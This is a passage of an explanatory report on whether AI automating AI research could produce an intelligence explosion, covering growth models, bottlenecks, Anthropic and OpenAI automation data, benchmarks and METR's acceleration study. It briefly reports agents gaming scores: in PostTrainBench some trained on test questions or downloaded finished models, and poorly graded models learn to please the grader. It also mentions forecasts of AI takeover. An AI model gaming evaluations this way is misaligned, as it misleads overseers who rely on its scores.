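These figures rest on a long extrapolation and leave out reinforcement learning and everything else developed since 2023. A fixed stock of chips can also be large. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out that if progress depends on scale, the ability gained at a fixed training budget may be much greater when the budget is large, and leading companies have very large budgets. The loop could still slow if the next great method needs more chips than a company has, or looks so unimpressive in small tests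 that nobody tries it at full scale.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with the formula

ability = min(A, T) × T

where T is the compute used for training and min means the smaller of the two numbers. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles ability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing.

They also suggest why the future might differ from the past. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because, with compute growing, they had little reason to look for others. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for ways to use them better, as some university laboratories do now. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

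### Data for training

Chan and colleagues report that, after 2028, internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Under the Chinchilla rule, a hundredfold increase in training compute requires ten times as much text. A software intelligence explosion would put less strain on the supply, because a fixed stock of chips limits how much text a training run can process. But human text mostly teaches what humans already know, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that is better at the task than they are.

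In mathematics and programming, developers have largely avoided both problems by using reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, because the model no longer needs a person to show it the answer. Much of AI research suits this approach because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the error falls faster.

Training on tasks that a program can check works less well in other subjects. In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment, which is slower, more expensive and less certain. No program can test a business strategy or a work of history, and a model trained with a poor grader learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even if the work is bad. The most important open question about data is probably how far training on checkable tasks improves a model's judgement on other tasks.

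Data may also account for some of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think better filtering of pretraining text gives a one-off gain, but companies can keep producing new tasks for post-training, which AI systems could help design. If so, data would slow the loop without stopping it, at least in fields with reliable checks.

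### Tasks that still need people

AI may be able to do most research tasks long before it can do all of them. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to this situation:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and S is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI speeds up 90 days of that work tenfold. That part now takes 9 days and the rest still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days and is finished about 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 10 days would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed tenfold.

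| Share of work AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The law assumes that every project needs the same mixture of tasks, but researchers can sometimes do more of the tasks that have become easy, for instance by running many rough tests instead of one that requires careful judgement. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks as a separate quantity that researchers need to measure, alongside the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

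Human tasks could rule out unlimited acceleration and still allow an intelligence explosion in the looser sense, since Chan and colleagues' example reaches its tenfold ceiling in 17 months.

The ceiling also rises as the human share falls, from 10 when the share is 10 per cent to 100 when it is 1 per cent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI that many models combine. Greater efficiency lets the same chips do more of the work that AI can already do, while greater capability reduces the share of work that only humans can do. In the paper, μ is the percentage by which this share shrinks when the level of technology rises by 1 per cent.

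Putting μ into the growth equation gives a rough idea of how fast automation would have to advance for progress to accelerate. If projects need tasks in fixed proportions, AI's part takes almost no time and the human staff stays the same size, the effective research workforce grows in proportion to A^μ. Progress then accelerates only if μ × r is above 1. With an r of 1.4, μ has to exceed 0.71, so each doubling of A must cut the human share by at least 39 per cent. That pace is demanding but not absurd while many tasks remain to be automated. The condition would fail as soon as a few tasks proved impossible to automate.

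*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most optimistic reply to the worry about bottlenecks. Its model covers several fields of research at once. Software and chip research help each other, and the extra economic output pays for more of both. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and just 5 per cent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if automation advances quickly enough.

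It is uncertain whether that last condition holds because, as Chan and colleagues point out, there are no good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would hold up the rest. The model does show that a limit on software research alone need not limit the whole process. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself, with better odds for the slower loops: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production.

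### Training time and parallel research

Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't let anyone use a model before it is finished. By Ord's theorem on generation time, growth can't become infinite in a finite time if each loop takes at least some fixed minimum time.

Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model through post-training, without repeating the pretraining, or by using efficiency gains to make training shorter. If A rises fourfold, a company could train a model as good as its last one in about three weeks instead of three months, or train for six weeks and still use twice as much effective compute as before. It has to divide every gain between speed and quality. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how far either post-training or shorter training can go.

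Research also contains many smaller steps that can't start until others are finished. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over.

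The standard growth model has no such limit. Trammell proposes that useful research effort is either the effort available or the amount that existing tools can divide up, coordinate and recombine, whichever is smaller. He calls those tools "parallelization technology" and gives the example of software that lets many AI agents work as a team.

What happens after full automation then depends on how fast these tools improve:

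- If they improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than the technology that the research produces, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

In Trammell's model, an r above 1 is therefore necessary for an explosion on fixed inputs but no longer enough.

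AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects a large increase in the number that can usefully work together, but this would raise that limit only once. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. He suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, though developers may eventually train AI teams that think more diversely than human ones.

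There is hardly any direct evidence on this limit. The closest comes from an experiment by the evaluation group METR, which Cunningham and colleagues describe. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Spending on human labour kept producing gains for much longer, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent improvement. The agents' results came from a single run, and the experiment tested more spending rather than more agents. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period, to see when the extra agents start to duplicate work.

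### Acceleration in checkable tasks

Most of these limits are weaker where a computer can check the work quickly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which affect the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms while progressing much more slowly at most other jobs.

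Suppose that each 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency, A, makes A rise 1.2 per cent faster. Since 1.2 is above 1, the growth rate of A rises. Suppose also that with each 1 per cent rise in A, the benefit to broad abilities of the next 1 per cent shrinks by 0.3 per cent. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the relevant total for broad abilities is then 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9. Since this is below 1, the growth rate of broad abilities falls. Both could happen at once if cheap automatic checks helped AI surpass the best human programmers while a shortage of data held it back in other fields.

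Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. A narrow acceleration would still include much of mathematics and software development, and perhaps some computational chemistry. It might also broaden, because a system that only optimised algorithms could discover how to make models learn from very few examples or keep learning while in use, and such a method might quickly improve the abilities that had lagged behind.

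### Growth spurts

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the training process. Cunningham and colleagues consider a process with two necessary parts, whose efficiencies are A₁ and A₂. Efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed, and the compute costs of the two parts add up, so

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose each part needs half a unit of compute at first, so A₁ and A₂ are both 2 and A is 1. If AI improves only the second part, the result is as follows.

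| A₂ | Compute needed, 1/A | Overall efficiency, A | Rise in A from a further 1% rise in A₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50% |
| 20 | 0.55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 200 | 0.505 | 1.98 | 0.01% |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0% |

A hundredfold improvement in the second part doesn't quite double overall efficiency, because the first part still takes half a unit. Progress can accelerate at first and then stall, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

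The size of the spurt depends on how much of the compute AI can save. If the part it can improve uses 90 per cent of the total, overall efficiency can rise at most tenfold. At a rate of threefold a year, that is about two years of progress, which AI systems might achieve in a few months before the spurt ended.

Growth would resume if AI then learned to improve the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work that takes little computing power and time to check, such as running models more efficiently or getting better answers from an existing model. New network designs would probably come later, because testing one properly requires training a model with it, which takes chips and time.

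## What AI does in AI research in 2026

AI research in 2026 looks very uneven, as we would expect if AI speeds up quickly checked work first. Company records show how much of the work AI does, but not whether it has made progress faster. Controlled tests show whether a system can do a particular research task. Trends in model scores can show that the pace has changed, but not why. Experts can draw on experience that companies don't publish, but their opinions also reflect their hopes and fears.

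### Code at Anthropic

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. By the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

The share of Anthropic's code that AI writes depends on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have put it at 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. An earlier outside estimate, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, found 90 per cent plausible for all code of any use, but put the share of merged code at about half.

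The eightfold rise in code is a poor guide to the speed of research, and Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If engineers had spent half their time coding, then by Amdahl's law they could finish at most twice as many projects, and so write at most twice as much code, even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise means something else has changed too. Engineers may be putting more code into each project, or taking on projects they would once have skipped. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer researchers' productivity from the code figures, and this limit came up in a discussion of his work. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

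Anthropic gives an example of a project that would not have happened without Claude. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Since nobody was going to spend four years on it, the fixes were probably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

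Staff estimates of their own productivity have different problems. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation was the median answer of 130 research employees in March 2026, who compared working with Claude Mythos Preview to working without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) had already objected that a staff survey gave little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In METR's own 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Those tools are now obsolete, but people may be no better at judging how much AI speeds them up.

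Researchers also disagree about how much a given productivity gain would speed up AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress would be twice as fast if researchers worked five times as fast. It puts the figure at around eight times in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Much of the disagreement is about how much the need for experiments and chips slows research.

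### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic released a more direct measure. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee Anthropic's agents, and how the company divides its compute.

The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* how Anthropic built its automation index. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded AI's role on a scale devised by Epoch AI. AI plays no part at level 0, completes most of the task from a broad instruction under human supervision at level 4, and needs no human involvement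 at level 5.

By August, Claude was working at level 4 on about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It was at least collaborating with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but had not reached level 5 on any of it.

A rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is very fast, and leading a task is a much higher standard than writing some of its code. But Claude models did the grading, and nobody outside the company has published a check of the grades. The effect on research so far could also be modest. The index weights tasks by the human time they take. If the tasks Claude led had taken no human time and nothing else had changed, the staff could have done 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as much work. Claude's help with the other tasks would add to that.

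Narayanan, who co-wrote *AGI is not a milestone*, argues that the index does not show that an intelligence explosion is close. In his view, people can delegate a task without fully automating it, and can automate many tasks without making faster progress. He expects humans to keep the work that falls between tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential. He compares AI research with software engineering, where AI now writes almost all the code at many companies. Those companies release software moderately faster, but it is unclear whether their users have benefited. He also warns that researchers who rely on similar models may end up with similar ideas.

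His comparison is a good reason not to read the index as a measure of progress. But it is less reassuring about the future, because a software company's output depends on what customers want and can absorb, while a laboratory can use a better training method as soon as it finds one.

### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI published its own records in September, when it announced that it had an automated research intern. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Until June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

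The median researcher was then using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. By October the figure was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This growth fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a short analysis for Epoch AI.

OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports the share of delegated tasks that the agents finished without help. The table breaks this down by how long the tasks would take a person.

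| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's researchers changed which tasks they delegated over these months, so part of the rise may come from choosing more suitable ones. Success also varied widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. The agents were therefore still unreliable at some of the jobs that matter most for efficiency, even within programming and engineering, where computers can check much of the work.

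Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. Spending per researcher quadrupled in about two months, while success on the shorter tasks took seven months to double. This may be sensible, because a researcher can start four agents on four ideas and keep the one result that works, if it is easy to tell which one that is. More than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers now run at least four agents at once at their daily peak.

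OpenAI also ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since it began counting in January 2025, but its compute had grown considerably too. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

In a survey for the November report, 101 people said how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 per cent. Taken literally, this means 60 people with agents are worth about as much as 100 without them, so agents make each person roughly 1.7 times as productive. That is well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported, although the two surveys asked different questions and neither measured actual work.

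The most direct evidence of AI improving AI comes from interviews in the same report. Researchers said that the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. They still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop" (large amounts of poor output). One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than AI.

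### Tests of research ability

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results show that AI has overtaken people at improving a program when someone else has set the goal and a computer can time every attempt. The speedups depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they do not mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast.

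*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) sets a broader task, in which an agent gets a small pretrained model, one chip and ten hours to improve the model's score on a given benchmark. The best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions that the models' own developers had post-trained. On narrow goals, agents could do better than the developers. One agent raised a Google model's score for using software functions to 89 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. Some agents cheated, for example by training on the test questions or downloading a finished model instead of training one. The agents used models from early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher, but cheating is a lasting problem for anyone who wants to leave AI research to agents that try to maximise a score.

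Other tests cover a whole project. In one Anthropic test, agents had to find out how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23 in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97 after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents thought of their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared what they found.

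However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The second limitation matters more for an intelligence explosion, because full-scale tests need scarce chips.

In March 2026, Chris Lu and colleagues described in *Nature* a system called The AI Scientist, which proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes a paper about them. They had submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, and the reviewers scored one highly enough for acceptance. Workshops have lower standards than the conferences that host them, so the result shows that AI could produce a passable small paper, but doesn't show that it could find an important method.

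### Choosing what to try next

An AI's judgement about which experiments are worth running is harder to test than its ability to carry them out. Anthropic picked 129 moments from research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

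The test favours the models, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the human had made a poor decision. At 127 other moments, when the human's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Since every model faced the same moments, the rise from 51 to 64 per cent still suggests that the models' judgement is improving, though less than their ability to speed up code.

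Tests of open-ended work point to the same weakness. Narayanan reports that his group's study of agents doing open-ended research found they were limited in creativity and judgement, though he thinks developers might overcome this soon. In Epoch AI's November test of six recent models on its own work, none met the standard it expects of employees. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two models have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

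The models in Epoch's test also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This is a serious fault in a system meant to improve itself, because such a system has to recognise which results are better. The fault does less harm when a program measures the result, as in Anthropic's speed test, than when a model judges it.

### Time horizons and benchmark scores

Most of these tests are too new to show a long-term trend. The longest-running measure of AI's ability to work alone is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time humans typically take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and then gave the same tasks to models. METR found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

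Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months and gives three of its own models as examples. Doubling every four months means an eightfold rise each year, compared with a 3.3-fold rise when doubling takes seven months.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A year later | About 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Two years later | About 12 hours |

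Across these three models, the time horizon grew rapidly, but its growth did not accelerate. It rose more than twentyfold in the first year and eightfold in the second. The case for a faster trend depends on the full set of models from all developers.

METR's test is also running out of hard enough tasks. METR found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what the test could measure. Once models can do nearly all the tasks, small changes in the task set or in the number of failures can change the estimate a lot. Time horizons are therefore good evidence of a faster pace up to early 2026, but they can't show clearly what has happened since.

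The ECI does not have the same ceiling, because Epoch AI can add harder benchmarks to it. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. In November 2026 Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high, a gain that would take a little over four months at the usual rate. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later. Epoch AI reported that the new record beat the earlier trend, but scores rise in jumps when companies release new models, so one jump is weak evidence of a change in pace.

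Revenue can also mislead because the combined growth of several companies can speed up even when no single company's growth does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company with revenue of $90 grows 3.5-fold a year, and another with $10 grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total.

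### METR's estimate of a doubled pace

The best evidence on whether AI progress itself has sped up comes from a METR study of Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks examining test results for released and unreleased models, along with figures for training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

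| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range from different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. If that estimate is right, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

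Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. At that rate, 14 points a year corresponds to an 8.6-fold annual rise in effective compute, roughly what one would expect if chips and algorithmic efficiency each contributed a factor of three. Doubling the pace to 28 points a year would require a rise of about 75-fold. If chips still contributed a factor of three, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 25-fold a year. That is within the range of twofold to fiftyfold that Ho considers likely once post-training is included, but it is high enough to raise the possibility that some recent gains are specific to the benchmarks.

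The study has other weaknesses. METR had to judge what Anthropic would have achieved without AI, because the study was not a controlled experiment. The figure was lower when other companies were included, which could mean that Anthropic uses AI more effectively than its rivals or that part of its gain has nothing to do with AI. Much of the evidence came from clear, checkable tasks, so research with vaguer goals may have sped up less.

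Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions, but it adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had warned that public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. It judged the existing evidence too poor for measuring the trend or forecasting where it would lead.

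METR's result still deserves more weight than the figures on code or spending, because METR was independent, saw data that no outsider had seen before, and measured how fast the models were improving rather than how busy the staff were. Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, and AI is probably one of the main reasons, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

### Naam's case against an explosion

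In late September, before METR published its study, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argued in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI's contribution to its own development was still far too weak to cause an explosion. He accepts that AI already helps improve itself and expects it to progress faster than nearly any other technology. But he calculates that the feedback loop would have to be about five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

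Naam believes that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive figures for AI's work translate into much smaller gains in progress. He also believes companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace, so better AI may only be making up for the growing difficulty of research. He sees no sign of runaway acceleration, and thinks OpenAI's own data show how weak the feedback loop is.

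Cunningham and colleagues' test for self-sustaining acceleration gives a figure close to his. With their threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and the lower estimate of 3 per cent more research effort per ECI point, the loop would need to be about five times as strong to pass. With Ho's tenfold gain, it would need to be only about 2.6 times as strong. Naam's conclusion that the loop is too weak still holds, but by a much smaller margin.

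METR's study provides the strongest answer to Naam's suggestion that better AI is only helping companies keep up with the increasing difficulty of finding new methods. ECI points roughly track the logarithm of effective compute, so if models gain points twice as fast, effective compute is growing at twice its former percentage rate. Unless compute itself grew faster, research gains must have more than made up for the increasing difficulty. If Naam were right, the pace would have stayed the same.

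In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) goes further and concludes from METR's study that Anthropic has already met the threshold of dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Anthropic meets the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In its filing to sell shares to the public, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

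Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the next year will bring as much progress as used to take two years. If the pace keeps doubling every year, the next year will bring about 2.9 years' worth and the year after that about 5.8. Progress would be faster still if each doubling took less time than the last.

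METR's result does not show which of these is happening. Anthropic's chip supply and staff were growing throughout the study, and a loop that could not sustain itself could still raise the pace while these outside inputs kept increasing. Testing Naam's main claim would require knowing whether progress would keep accelerating if the inputs stopped growing. Naam was probably wrong that progress was not accelerating, at least at Anthropic, but nobody has yet shown that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

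The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is undecided about who is right. In Smith (2026), *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he doubts that debates about AI safety should centre on this question. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he had written that AI would probably soon become strongly superhuman at most things, with or without an explosion.

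### What researchers expect

In 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, who took the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed that AI would go from assisting AI developers to developing AI autonomously, but disagreed about how soon this would happen and what would follow.

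The interviewers sought out leading researchers at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and at universities such as Berkeley, Princeton and Stanford. A group chosen this way can show which arguments influential researchers find convincing, but 20 out of 25 is not an estimate of opinion across the field. People who worry about automated research may also have been more willing to be interviewed about it.

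Academic researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. Company researchers use the newest models every day and see results that outsiders do not, so they may know more. But they also chose to work at companies that expect AI to transform the world, and many have money at stake in its success. The events of the following year supported the company researchers' view of how quickly AI would take over research tasks, but did not settle the main disagreement, which was whether such automation leads to explosive growth.

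Forecasts from the same period were more cautious. For a small pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. METR later estimated a speedup of 1.9 times at Anthropic, with an interval reaching 2.8, which suggests that one company was already a good part of the way to a threefold speedup by October 2026. Both groups would probably give higher probabilities now.

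*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how several well-known forecasters revised their views after METR's study. Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test for a slow takeoff, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he agrees with sceptics that current models lack basic learning abilities, which limits how useful they are in ordinary jobs. He also rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate all office work.

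These forecasters revised their forecasts largely in response to a single study of one company, and most of them have not seen the evidence that Anthropic removed from it. Their revised forecasts should therefore not count as several independent pieces of evidence for an intelligence explosion.

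## What an intelligence explosion would do to society

An intelligence explosion would begin in a few companies' data centres. Before it changed most people's lives, AI systems would have to produce useful ideas, someone would have to test those ideas, factories would have to make the resulting products, and hospitals, businesses and governments would have to adopt them. A delay at any of these steps would hold up everything after it. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI that is superhuman at nearly everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval take time.

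Some effects need far fewer steps. A program that finds weaknesses in other programs needs no factory, and neither does a message designed to win over a particular official. So an explosion would probably bring cyberattacks and skilled persuasion well before new medicines.

### A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. To illustrate this, it imagines the last hundred years compressed into ten. The table applies the same compression to some well-known events.

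| Events | Actual interval | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of nuclear fission to the bombing of Hiroshima | 6 years 8 months | 8 months |
| Hiroshima to the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 years | 2 years 4 months |
| Proposal for the World Wide Web to the first iPhone | 18 years | 22 months |

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to be uneven. Work that AI can do on computers speeds up most, while elections, court cases and the growth of trust between governments speed up much less. If everything sped up equally, diplomats would also think and negotiate ten times faster, and the gap between the bomb and the treaty would shrink in proportion. But if the compressed century began in 1925 and the diplomats still needed 23 years, they would sign the treaty about 15 years after the decade ended.

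Some of these processes are slow for good reasons. AI could draft a law in a minute, but the months of debate that normally follow let people find its flaws and object. A study of whether a drug is safe to take for five years lasts at least five years unless researchers find a reliable earlier sign of harm.

The thought experiment probably exaggerates how much daily life would change. The iPhone depended on inventions, factories, mobile networks and millions of customers, and inventions are the easiest of these to speed up. A century of discoveries in a decade is therefore more plausible than a century of social change. The discoveries alone could still force governments to make many decisions very quickly.

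MacAskill and Moorhouse call the most important and least reversible of these decisions "grand challenges". Contrary to a common view, they argue that solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, would not settle everything. People would still have to deal with new weapons, decide whether digital beings have rights, and agree on who owns resources in space. Whoever controlled the best systems might also try to seize power.

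MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that we can't leave all of these problems for superintelligent advisers to solve later, because some will arise before such advisers exist and some opportunities to act will pass early. For instance, governments could probably agree more easily on how to share resources in space before any of them could take those resources.

### Benefits that come sooner

Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to bring the benefits of AI years or decades sooner than its present pace of progress would. They mention medical cures and, more speculatively, factories that build things atom by atom. MacAskill and Moorhouse add much longer healthy lives, better tools for cooperation and government, and enough wealth to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy.

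Getting these things early matters a great deal. If a disease kills 500,000 people a year, a cure that arrives ten years sooner could save up to five million lives. Any policy that slows AI down risks a loss of this kind.

How much time AI would save depends on the steps it doesn't speed up. If a drug takes four years to discover and eight more to test and approve, instant discovery would cut patients' wait from 12 years to eight. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the tenfold speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

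### Threats that outrun defences

Chan and colleagues describe three dangers. The first is that AI could speed up threats more than protection against them. A virus spreads on its own, but a vaccine has to be manufactured, transported and given to one person at a time. AI might shorten the time it takes to design either, but design is only a small part of vaccination. If designing a vaccine takes 30 days and making and giving it takes 300, cutting the design time to one day reduces the total from 330 days to 301.

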